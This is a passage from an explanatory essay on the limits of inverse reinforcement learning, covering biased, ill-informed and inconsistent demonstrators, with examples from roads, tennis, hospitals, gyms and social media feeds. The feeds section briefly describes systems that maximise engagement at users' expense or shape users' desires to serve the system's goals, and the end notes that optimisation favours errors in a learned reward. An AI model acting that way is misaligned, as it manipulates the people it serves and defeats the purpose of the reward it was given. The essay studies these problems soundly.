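The proposed explanation is overfitting. If people look far ahead, a reward almost anywhere could explain a given move, so an observer with few demonstrations can easily infer the wrong reward. Assuming a shorter horizon rules out many of these rewards but also makes the model less like the expert, so the best horizon is a compromise.

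Xu and colleagues support this with a proof that the number of policies that could be optimal grows with the discount factor, starting from one when the discount factor is 0. But there seems to be only one such policy at 0 if the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation is fixed in advance. If the reward can favour any action, any policy could be optimal for someone who ignores the future. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

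An observer can choose the horizon by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues fitted rewards to 80% of the data with each of 20 discount factors and kept the factor whose reward best predicted the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing the factor with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

"Better" here means fewer wrong actions. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the inferred reward was closer to the expert's, and very different rewards can lead to much the same actions. Their experts also planned perfectly, so the result is about scarce data, not human short-sightedness. Kim and colleagues' crossing and highway tasks suggest that short-sightedness may vary with the situation.

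### Short-sighted choices that reveal more

Biases can also provide information. Suppose a woman can stop at a waypoint worth 1 or go on to a goal worth 3, and always takes whichever she values more. If she doesn't discount the future, she goes on to the goal however far away it is, and the observer learns only that the goal is worth more than 1.

Now suppose she is short-sighted, and each extra step halves the value of the goal to her. When the goal is one step beyond the waypoint, she values it at 1.5 and goes on, but when it is two steps beyond, she values it at 0.75 and stops. An observer who knows how short-sighted she is can infer that the goal is worth between 2 and 4, which is much more than the patient woman revealed.

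But the observer has to get the bias right. An observer who assumed that each step took away only 30% of the value would put the goal between about 1.4 and 2.0, which excludes the true value. One who assumed she was patient would conclude from her stopping that the goal was worth less than 1.

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan studied how human irrationality affects reward inference in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021), using many models of bias from psychology. According to Hong and colleagues, they showed that the reward inferred from an irrational person can be more accurate than the reward inferred from a perfectly rational expert, if the kind of irrationality is known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they also found that a wrong model of how people choose can cause large errors,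 which shrink as the model improves. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* cites other work in which watching people who were uncertain improved the inference.

These findings are a reason to study people's biases and not just treat them as noise, but the observer still has to learn those biases from something other than the choices it uses to infer their goals.

### Errors unrelated to the features of interest

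Skalse and Abate think no choice model will ever be completely free of error, "except possibly in very narrow domains". A narrow domain can also help when the model is wrong, if people's errors are small or unrelated to the features the observer cares about.

The habit of driving straight on distorted the inferred penalty for unpaved roads because the paved road was always the one straight ahead. Suppose instead that the unpaved road goes straight ahead at half the junctions. With the true penalty of 2 minutes, 73% of drivers take the unpaved road where it goes straight ahead and 27% take it where it doesn't. Overall the split is even, and an observer who doesn't know about the habit will correctly infer a penalty of 2 minutes. The effects don't always cancel this exactly, but in general such a habit just makes drivers look a little more careless than they are.

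Drivers probably miss turnings onto paved roads about as often as turnings onto unpaved ones, and an observer can check this by comparing the two kinds across the thousands of junctions in a large road network. Errors in bigger decisions are harder to separate from preferences. If a city planner gives too little thought to the distant future, her plans will look like those of someone who cares little about future residents. The observer can't compare these plans with ones that have no distant consequences, because almost everything she builds will still be standing in 50 years.

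## What the person knows and what the model leaves out

Someone can choose exactly as the choice model assumes and still mislead the observer, because she acts on what she believes about her options. In the unpaved-road example, the observer assumed that drivers knew how long each road took. Suppose they think the 12-minute paved road takes only 11. They then believe the unpaved road saves one minute, which adds 0.5 to the log-odds of taking it. Since the log-odds are −1, the lack of paving must contribute −1.5. Drivers will therefore accept 3 extra minutes to avoid an unpaved road, not the 4 the observer inferred.

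The fitted reward represents the drivers' false belief about travel time as a stronger dislike of gravel. As long as drivers hold that belief, the fitted reward correctly predicts their choice between these two roads. But if the council puts up a sign with the real travel time, the share taking the unpaved road will rise from 27% to 38%. The observer would predict no change, since both roads are the same as before.

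### One choice, two unknowns

The traffic count in this example tells the observer only how the penalty and the belief are related:

penalty for an unpaved road = 1 + 0.5 × (minutes drivers think it saves)

If drivers think the unpaved road saves 2 minutes, the penalty is 2.0. If they think the paved road takes only 8 minutes, 2 fewer than the unpaved one, the penalty is zero and they don't mind gravel. A longer count would measure the 27% more precisely, but every combination of believed travel times and penalty that satisfies the equation would still fit it.

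The problem is much larger when a person makes a sequence of choices. The value of an action then depends on the dynamics p(s′|s, a), and she can only act on her own beliefs about them. With 1,000 situations and three actions in each, her policy already leaves 1,000 numbers in her reward undetermined. Her beliefs add almost 3 million more unknowns, because she could expect any of the 1,000 situations to follow each action. Rawat and Rust use a similar count to show that behaviour can't determine preferences and beliefs together.

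Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then measure the dynamics from data and treat the result as what people believed. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point out that methods that learn from recorded transitions instead of a formula for the dynamics also make it, though less visibly.

An observer who knows the reward can solve the same equation for the belief. If a separate study had shown that the penalty for an unpaved road is 1.5, the observer could infer from the 27% that drivers expect to save one minute.

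### Where tennis players think their serves will work

In professional tennis the reward is nearly known, because the server wants to win the game. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied whether top players aim their serves at the receiver's left, right or body. Their data covered ten pairings, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with between 1,050 and 2,372 hard-court serves for each.

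They first estimated the real odds that each kind of serve would land in and that the server would then win the rally. They let these odds vary with the score and the direction of the server's previous serves, then used them to compute the best direction at every stage of a game. Nadal won 71% of his service games against Djokovic, but by this calculation he could have won about 92%, and all ten servers could have done better. The gain on each point is much smaller than the gain on a game. A server who raises his chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%.

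To infer what the players believed, Anderson and colleagues looked for odds that would make the players' actual serves close to the best ones. These odds depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. The inferred odds imply that he should have won only 64% if he was planning for the whole game, but 81% if he was planning only for the current point. Across the ten pairings, the version based on planning for the point fitted best in four, the version based on the current serve alone in three, and the whole-game version in one. In the other two, a purely descriptive model did better than all three.

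These players would have lost almost nothing by planning only for the current point if they had known the real odds. Anderson and colleagues therefore blame the losses mainly on false beliefs about the players' strengths and weaknesses. An observer who assumed that Nadal knew the odds would have had to attribute the same serves to a preference, such as a taste for variety.

The evidence for false beliefs is suggestive but not conclusive. The inferred odds were fitted both to where the players served and to what happened next, so they reflect the facts as well as the players' beliefs. The gains were also calculated on the assumption that the receiver doesn't adapt, although mixed strategies that are harder to detect still improved on the players' own. Several earlier studies, one covering nearly 500,000 serves, found that servers were about equally likely to win a point whichever direction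 they chose, as expected if they chose well. Anderson and colleagues reached a different result largely because they allowed for the direction of previous serves. When they didn't, they found unequal odds of winning a point in only two of the ten pairings.

### What people think their controls do

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred people's beliefs as a step towards inferring their goals. Their method has two stages:

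1. Give the person several tasks with known rewards. Find the dynamics she would have to believe in for her actions to be most probable, assuming softmax choice and the soft Bellman equation.
2. Watch her on a task with an unknown reward, and fit the reward using those believed dynamics instead of the real ones.

The first stage needs more than one task. With only one, the observer could explain anything she did by supposing that she thinks every button takes her straight to the target.

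In the experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their play was slower than the real game's. Reddy and colleagues then wrote a program to help them. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program inferred what she expected to happen and took the action that would come closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully much more often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

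The inferred physics was useful, but the players may not have believed in it. A player who understands the game perfectly but reacts too slowly would also do better if everything happened more slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which might have helped whatever the players believed. The experiment compared assistance only with no assistance, so it can't show which explanation is right.

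Reddy and colleagues tested the second stage, in which the observer infers a reward, only on simulated users. These users moved around a small grid with mixed-up buttons, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover their rewards when it assumed they knew what the buttons did, and succeeded when it used the beliefs learned in the first stage. Another method, which estimated the rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect if both have to be inferred from the same choices.

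### Unrecorded information, impossible actions and long plans

People may also know more than the observer, or have fewer options than the observer thinks. In an essay republished by the Alignment Forum, the AI researchers Steinhardt and Evans describe ways that an observer's mistakes about people's knowledge and options distort the inferred reward.

In one of their examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. The opposite mistake occurs when the person has information the observer lacks, as when a long detour looks irrational to an observer who didn't hear the traffic report.

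A model can also include actions that people can't take. If a driver's van is too tall for a bridge on the shorter road, an observer who doesn't know this will infer that she strongly dislikes that road. Leaving out an action that people can take also distorts the inference. If the people who most hate gravel roads go by train and the observer counts only cars, the remaining drivers will make gravel roads look more acceptable than most people find them.

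It isn't always clear what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values is a disputed question about the mind. An observer who uses ready-made software to label the actions in the film will adopt the answer built into the software without having considered the question.

Long plans are difficult to infer from behaviour because most of their steps look pointless on their own. If someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100, an observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An observer who understands the plan could reach 100%, but a few small errors about how it works would bring the score below 99%. Choosing the model that predicts best would then give the wrong reward. The data may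 also omit the plan's outcome. A website can record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not that she passes the exam and gets an internship.

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that a closer look would reveal the goal, since a student preparing for an exam reads about the topics likely to come up. They don't rely on this, because models that capture the real mechanism don't always predict better. In language modelling, programs that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words had predicted the next word better than programs that represented its grammar.

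### Why hospital treatment stays hard

Clinicians in intensive care notice things that the patient's record leaves out, such as grey skin or a confused answer, and these can determine which treatment they choose. Intensive care otherwise looks like a promising domain for IRL, because clinicians have years of training, choose among a limited number of treatments and mostly agree that the patient should survive, while monitors record the patient's condition day and night.

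Suppose 200 patients have the same blood pressure and test results on record, but clinicians can see at the bedside that 100 of them are sicker than the rest. A drug lowers the sicker patients' risk of death from 50% to 30%. It makes no difference to the others, whose risk is 10% either way. The clinicians know this, and mostly give the drug to the patients it helps:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
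|---|---|---|
| Visibly sicker | 90 patients, 27 die | 10 patients, 5 die |
| Others | 10 patients, 1 dies | 90 patients, 9 die |
| All patients | 100 patients, 28 die | 100 patients, 14 die |

An observer who has only the record can't tell which patients were sicker, so they see only the bottom row. Patients who received the drug died twice as often as those who didn't, so it seems to cause 14 extra deaths per 100 patients. Yet clinicians gave it to half the patients, which under softmax choice means they were indifferent between giving and withholding it. If they knew its effects, they must have seen some other benefit large enough to make up for the extra deaths.

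The clinicians' real preferences are almost the reverse. Their log-odds of giving the drug are 2.2 for the sicker patients and −2.2 for the others. The 20-point reduction in risk accounts for the difference of 4.4, so the drug's drawbacks, such as side effects, matter as much to them as 10 points of risk. They prefer to give the drug only if it saves at least 10 lives per 100.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Suppose clinicians get patients who are well enough out of bed to exercise, and exercise has no effect on survival. The patients who exercise will still survive more often because they were healthier to begin with. An observer will think that exercise saves lives, and that clinicians who withhold it from so many patients must dislike it. Some of those patients couldn't have stood up, so the observer is also wrong to assume that the clinicians could have chosen exercise for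 them.

Testing the model on held-out patients wouldn't expose either mistake, because the model would predict their treatment as well as the recorded measurements allow. A randomised trial of the drug would help more, because it would show that the drug prevents 10 deaths per 100 on average. An observer who used this figure would correctly infer how much the drawbacks matter in this example, but would still mistake the careful selection of patients for chance. If a system gave the drug to a random half of the patients, 40 of the sicker ones would die instead of 32.

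Diagnostic tests cause a further problem. A scan helps the patient only through what the clinician learns from it. If the model's situations describe only the patient, the scan appears to cost money and achieve nothing, so the observer has to conclude that clinicians like ordering scans. To avoid this, the model would have to include what the clinician believes and how each result would change those beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work in cognitive science by Baker and colleagues that models people this way, as planners who may act on false beliefs. To do the same in a hospital, someone would first have to find out what each clinician believed.

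### Demonstrators who are still learning

Beliefs also change with experience. A driver who has just moved to a town may try the unpaved road a few times and then stop using it. An observer who assumes she knew both roads from the start will treat her early trips as evidence that she didn't much mind gravel.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated this problem on a 5 by 5 grid with 25 possible rewards. When the observer assumed that a learner already knew the grid, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the 4% of a random guess, even after 181 demonstrations. The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them. Treating an experienced agent as a learner caused a similar failure.

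An observer who accounts for the person's learning simulates one learner for each possible reward. After every demonstration, the observer checks how well each simulated learner predicted the person's actions, then gives all of them the experience the person just had. In most cases this worked well even when the observer was wrong about some details of how the person learns.

A learner's choices can even reveal more about her preferences than an expert's. Suppose a machine has two buttons, and each gives an apple half the time and a banana half the time. Someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't reveal which fruit she prefers. Someone who doesn't know it, and gets an apple on her first try, will tend to press the same button again if she likes apples and switch if she prefers bananas, so her mistake reveals her preference.

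Giles and Chan also built four rewards that differed only by potentials, so a person who knew the environment would behave identically under all of them. Their simulated learner's behaviour did depend on which reward she had, because she began by valuing every action at zero, and a potential could make the actions she had tried look better or worse than the ones she hadn't. When her choices were fairly consistent, an observer who knew how she learned could be almost certain which reward was the right one.

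Their learners all followed simple rules, repeating whatever had worked. People also learn from instructions, from watching others and by analogy with things they have done before. It is an open question whether a roughly correct model of learning would be good enough for them.

### Seeing what the person sees

Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to assume full knowledge when people choose their favourite photos from a display. The display contains everything the person needs to know, and the observer can store it. Familiar road routes come close to this, since regular drivers know the roads and a navigation company can record the traffic reports it gave them.

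The inference is safest when the model records what the person sees and the person understands the task. Neither condition is enough alone. A beginner at chess sees the same board as the observer but may not notice that her next move loses the queen. An experienced nurse may understand a patient very well from signs that nobody records. Both conditions can fail in a single business decision. A director may turn down a merger because of a colleague's remark at lunch and a wrong guess about next year's sales, and the minutes will probably mention neither.

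## When one person's choices conflict

Someone who knows exactly what each option leads to may still plan one thing and do another. IRL fits a single reward to all of that person's choices. Unless the choice model explains how the same person could both make the plan and act against it, the observer has to treat either the plan or the action as noise.

### Present bias

Suppose a woman prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100. The exponential discounting that IRL normally assumes can't produce this reversal. A discount factor below about 0.91 a day would explain why she takes the $100 today, but it would also make her prefer the $100 when both payments are a month away.

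Her extra weight on whatever happens now is called *present bias*. One model of it, *hyperbolic discounting*, divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the bias. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 to her today, so she takes the $100. When the $100 is a month away, it is worth $3.23 to her and the $110 a day later is worth $3.44, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

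*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites extensive evidence that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than exponential discounting does. In its gym example, joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits +30. With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so someone who hasn't joined values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which beats going home for 0. Once they have joined, they value exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so they would rather go home.

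What she does depends on whether she foresees this. A *naive* person joins because she doesn't foresee it, and then never exercises. A *sophisticated* person foresees it and doesn't join. A third kind, whom Skalse and Abate call *resolute*, sticks to her original plan and exercises. All three want the same things and discount in the same way, but an observer who assumed exponential discounting might conclude that the naive woman enjoys paying for gyms and that the sophisticated one doesn't care about fitness.

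### Temptation on the way to lunch

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) presents a model that infers a person's preferences together with her present bias and false beliefs. In its examples, people walk around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so someone close to a doughnut shop can be tempted by it even if the café would give her more reward overall.

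Alice sets out on the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and stops there. This is a poor plan whatever she wants, because another doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the temptation and eats at the café.

The observer starts with a range of possible rewards, beliefs, discount strengths and noise levels, and assumes the person is a non-discounter, naive or sophisticated. Bayesian inference then finds the combinations that make the walk most probable. Alice must be either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, because she headed there, but not by enough to resist the doughnut. If the noodle shop is closed, another possible explanation for Beth's walk is that she hoped to eat noodles there.

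In another test, someone eats doughnuts on two trips and reaches the café by the long route on a third. The model gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. A model without present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the third trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. When 120 people had seen earlier trips suggesting a preference for the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Other participants, who had not seen that history, more often suggested a false belief or a different preference. The model's inferences showed the same pattern. Temptation explains the walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

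For the three trips, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the person preferred the café, which is hardly different from an even split. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model's 59%, but the first figure is the share of people who chose the café and the second is the probability that it was the favourite. If everyone had thought the café was 59% likely to be the favourite, all 50 should have chosen it.

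The walkers are also fictional, so agreement with human judges shows only that the model's inferences match people's, which doesn't establish that it would recover a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the need for a better standard. Their model assumes softmax errors and the hyperbolic formula, and it treats every value within certain limits as equally likely before any data come in. It also defines a person's real preference as her total reward without discounting, so giving in to the doughnut automatically counts as a mistake. That is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be derived from behaviour.

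### How little choices reveal about present bias

Suppose the observer is certain that a woman is naive and knows exactly how she discounts. Her behaviour at the gym still fits more than one reward:

| | Joining | Exercising | Afterwards | Total if she exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | −1 | −16 | +30 | +13 |
| Second reward | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, joining looks 1 better than going home, and once she has joined, exercising looks 1 worse than going home. She therefore behaves the same way under both, even if she makes softmax errors. But a friend who cared about her total reward should push her to exercise under the first and let her enjoy her membership without going under the second.

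If a person discounts exponentially and the dynamics are known, the rewards that fit her behaviour all imply the same best plan for her. Skalse and Abate prove that this isn't true of other kinds of discounting. In nearly every task that ends, each reward has an alternative that fits the same behaviour but gives a consistent planner a different best policy. The only exception is a planner who discounts the first step exactly as the person does.

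Economists usually use a simpler model, in which one factor shrinks everything after today and another shrinks it again for each day of delay. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that some reward fits the data whatever these two factors are. The observer can narrow the possibilities by finding something that changes the future without changing today's reward, such as a price rise announced for next month. Even then, they find that the data determine the product of the factors much better than either factor. Factors of 0.7 and 0.95 give tomorrow the same weight as 0.95 and 0.7, but the first pair describes someone who gives in to temptation and the second someone who is mostly impatient. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) obtains a unique answer, but assumes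 that the person fully foresees her own bias.

Someone who finishes a task just before its deadline may be procrastinating, or may be a consistent person who waited in the hope of a day when the task would be easier. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that if the chance of finishing rises towards the deadline, then for any degree of present bias, some distribution of how hard the task is each day fits the pattern. In their simulations, an analyst who assumes the wrong distribution estimates a present-bias factor between 0.56 and 0.82 for a perfectly consistent person, whose true factor is 1.

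Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for the reversals themselves, or for people who restrict their own future choices, for example by locking up their savings. This is better evidence because a consistent person has little reason to do it. But someone who doesn't restrict herself may still be biased. Heidhues and Strack prove that if the costs of a task vary in the same way every day, even a person who foresees her procrastination won't want an earlier deadline.

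### Feeds that people can't stop scrolling

Many people say they regret the time they spend on social media feeds. Feeds should otherwise suit IRL, because users have only a few actions, such as scrolling, liking, replying and leaving, and the platform records them in enormous numbers.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive part of the user sometimes moves on to the next post before the reflective part can decide whether to leave. The reflective part foresees this, and won't open the app if it expects the session to leave the user worse off overall.

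If q is the chance, after each post, that another would still interest her, she wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. If p is the chance that a post hooks her into viewing the next one regardless, she views another p/(1 − p) after she has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's *moreishness*. If a post she wants is worth v, and each post costs her W in time she could have spent elsewhere, then on average

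benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. A platform that starts with 10-post sessions could double their length in two ways:

| Content | Posts she wants | Posts after that | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More interesting (q = 0.95, p = 0) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 10/11) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

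A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two changes apart. If it made the moreish content slightly more moreish, the user would suddenly quit, so her sessions are longest at the point where she gets nothing out of the app.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to benefit its users, so the failure comes from its model of how users choose, not from greed. They also prove that maximising engagement works well if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The second condition matters because a padded video can hold someone longer than a short, useful one. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how moreish real feeds are.

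### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

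The algorithm's choices contained more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards people's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06. Engagement therefore seems to be a weak guide to which tweets people say they want, and a misleading one when the tweets are political.

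Milli and colleagues didn't record which of these tweets their participants would have clicked on. They relied on Twitter's own experiments, in which the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Some of the gap could therefore come from poor predictions by the algorithm rather than from conflict within the users.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) measured the conflict within individuals. They showed people aged 18 to 24 a mock feed and found that participants often engaged with posts from unreliable sources despite saying they wanted high-quality information. They interviewed 20 participants but excluded anyone whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the interviews can't show how common the conflict is.

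### Preferences formed while choosing

In all these cases, the person could have a settled preference that she fails to act on. But some experiments suggest that people have no settled preference on certain matters. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $10 over a 10% chance of $90, yet ask $8 to give up the first and $12 for the second.

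Fitting a reward to her choices would rank the gambles in the opposite order from fitting one to her prices. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. People may instead know which gamble they prefer but be bad at setting prices. In that case, the choices are better evidence of their preferences, though the data alone can't show this.

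Feeds can also change the people they learn from. In a 2023 experiment on X (formerly Twitter), reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had found no political effects, so not every feed does this. When a feed does change its users, the platform may fit their later behaviour better partly because it has changed what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that satisfying expressed preferences is therefore a poor test of a system. A system that follows people's choices and one that shapes their desires to serve the system's goals could both pass.

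*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues against the view that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences. It argues that her preferences needn't be the fundamental facts about what motivates her, the natural place to start in finding out what matters to her, or the final standard for what a system ought to do. For instance, the woman at the gym may want to exercise so that she can carry her grandchildren. If her doctor told her that swimming would serve that purpose better, her preference for the gym should disappear, and a system that had learned only the preference couldn't explain the change.

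This is a strong objection to treating an inferred reward as a full account of what is good for a person. It is a weaker objection to using IRL in a narrow domain, where a reward can usefully summarize her reasons as long as those reasons don't change.

### Asking for considered preferences

People may still have stable preferences that appear when they have the facts and time to think. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may say the next day that she wanted to stop at midnight. If she says the same a month later, that is some evidence that her answer describes her aim better than her scrolling does.

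A platform can use a few such answers to interpret a large amount of behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay, since the extra time indicates how moreish the content is. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising unwanted time, because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

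Surveys also have problems. Nobody can rate every post, and ratings of a few posts may not generalise to others. People may also give answers that make them look good, which is why Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia asked their interviewees to design a feed for an imaginary user instead of themselves. Milli and colleagues note that rating about twenty tweets in a row may have tired their participants.

A considered answer can also be one that other people would regret. For each participant, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the ten tweets that person most wanted, out of the twenty or so collected. It contained less anger and political hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A full-scale version might turn out differently, because there were so few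 tweets to choose from and half of them had been picked for engagement. Still, the result suggests that some political bias would remain after reflection.

How people are asked what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from interviews in which people reflected on what they wanted. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. When people instead specified their feed through a structured manual method, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference. The interviews may have uncovered wishes that the manual method missed, or helped people form new ones. Asking the same people again some weeks later, in different words, would help to distinguish these explanations.

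### One aim that lasts for the whole task

If a person's reward can change at any moment, an observer can explain any change in her behaviour as a change in what she wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the reward can then be ambiguous at every step. It proposes looking for the explanation in which the reward switches as few times as possible. If a commuter takes the motorway for 50 mornings and then the river road for 50, the observer infers that the reward changed once. This works well for someone who moves from one settled aim to another, but the observer would misread someone who is tempted every evening and regrets it every morning.

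Inferring what a person wants from her behaviour is more reliable when she has one aim that stays the same throughout the task and that she would endorse on reflection. A driver heading home usually wants to get there for the whole trip and rarely regrets it afterwards. The good and bad effects of a turn also come within the same short trip, which leaves little room for present bias. Someone scrolling a feed has no such aim, and may open it for the news, stay for an argument and later wish she had gone to bed. A city planner can't treat what residents want today as a fixed target either, because people who grow up in a new district will acquire some of their tastes from it.

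## Using an inferred reward in unfamiliar situations

Even a person with one stable aim reveals it only in the situations she has met. An observer who has inferred her reward usually wants to use it to act in situations that the record of her behaviour doesn't cover, or to act better than she did in those it does. Accurately predicting what she would do isn't enough for either purpose.

### The limit of imitation

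In his essay on Arbital, Christiano explains why better prediction doesn't by itself produce better decisions. His argument has five steps:

1. A system with a perfect model of a person can do what she would do. Accuracy takes it "exactly to human mimicry and no farther".
2. To do better than she does, the system has to depart from some of her behaviour and keep the rest.
3. It therefore needs to know which parts of her behaviour were mistakes.
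4. Two accounts of her mistakes can predict her equally well and still disagree about what to correct, so predictive accuracy can't choose between them.
5. Whatever account the designers choose on other grounds determines what the system does differently from her.

Suppose a man heats his living room to 23 degrees every evening and opens the window an hour later. A system that imitated him perfectly would do both. That is right if he enjoys a warm room followed by fresh air, but if he always sets the heating too high, the system should stop at 20 degrees and leave the window shut. Both explanations correctly predict what he does every evening, as expected from the theorem about planners and rewards.

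Softmax choice is one account of mistakes, but it treats only inconsistent behaviour as error. The man opens the window every evening, so an observer who assumed softmax would conclude that he likes opening it. A system built on that assumption would correct his occasional mistakes but preserve the ones he makes consistently.

IRL can still improve on imitation when the system is less capable than the person. Suppose a woman opens half her jars by hand and half with a knife trick that a robot can't master. A robot trained to copy her will try the knife trick half the time and fumble it. A robot that has inferred that she wants the jar open can use its hands every time, without needing a model of her mistakes. But this advantage shrinks as systems get better at copying people. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to make systems good at predicting people and matching experts, so he concentrates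 on the problems that would remain.

### Rewards that fit only near the demonstrations

A reward can fail in new situations even if the demonstrator made no mistakes. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this with a simulated point that had to reach a goal in the middle of a flat area. They gave several IRL methods the same four demonstrations, whose paths formed an X. A useful reward would rise towards the goal from every direction, but the maximum entropy methods learned rewards that were high along the X and low everywhere else.

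Those methods raise the reward of places that the expert visits more often than the current policy does. This helps a system imitate the expert, but the reward still tells us little about places the expert never went. The problem is worst for flexible rewards, such as a neural network that can give each position its own reward. The study of Pittsburgh taxis used a less flexible reward, in which the same weight on miles applied to every road on the map.

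BC-IRL instead trains the reward by letting a policy learn briefly from it, checking how closely the policy's actions match the expert's, and adjusting the reward to make the next match closer. The policy leaves the demonstrated paths while it learns, so the reward has to guide it off those paths too.

Szot and colleagues then used each reward to train a new policy from starting points that the demonstrations didn't cover. On average, the policy finished 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL, 0.36 with maximum entropy IRL and 0.53 with adversarial IRL. The last two figures are very uncertain because each comes from three training runs and has a standard error larger than the average. With three times as much training, adversarial IRL's policy got to within 0.08 of the goal. Its reward was therefore highest in nearly the right place, but provided little guidance towards it.

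A test with a simulated robot arm gave clearer results. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for targets inside a cube 20 cm wide. In the hardest test, the targets came from a cube 55 cm wide, with about 21 times the volume. A new policy trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time. One trained on adversarial IRL's reward succeeded 34% of the time, no better than plain imitation at 35%. On targets from the original cube, both rewards had produced policies that succeeded at least 96% of the time, so testing only on familiar targets would have shown almost no difference between them.

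### How optimisation exposes errors in a reward

An inferred reward used for prediction mainly needs to be right about the things people usually do, but one that a system maximises needs to be right about whichever option scores highest. If an error in the reward makes an option score too high, the system is more likely to choose that option.

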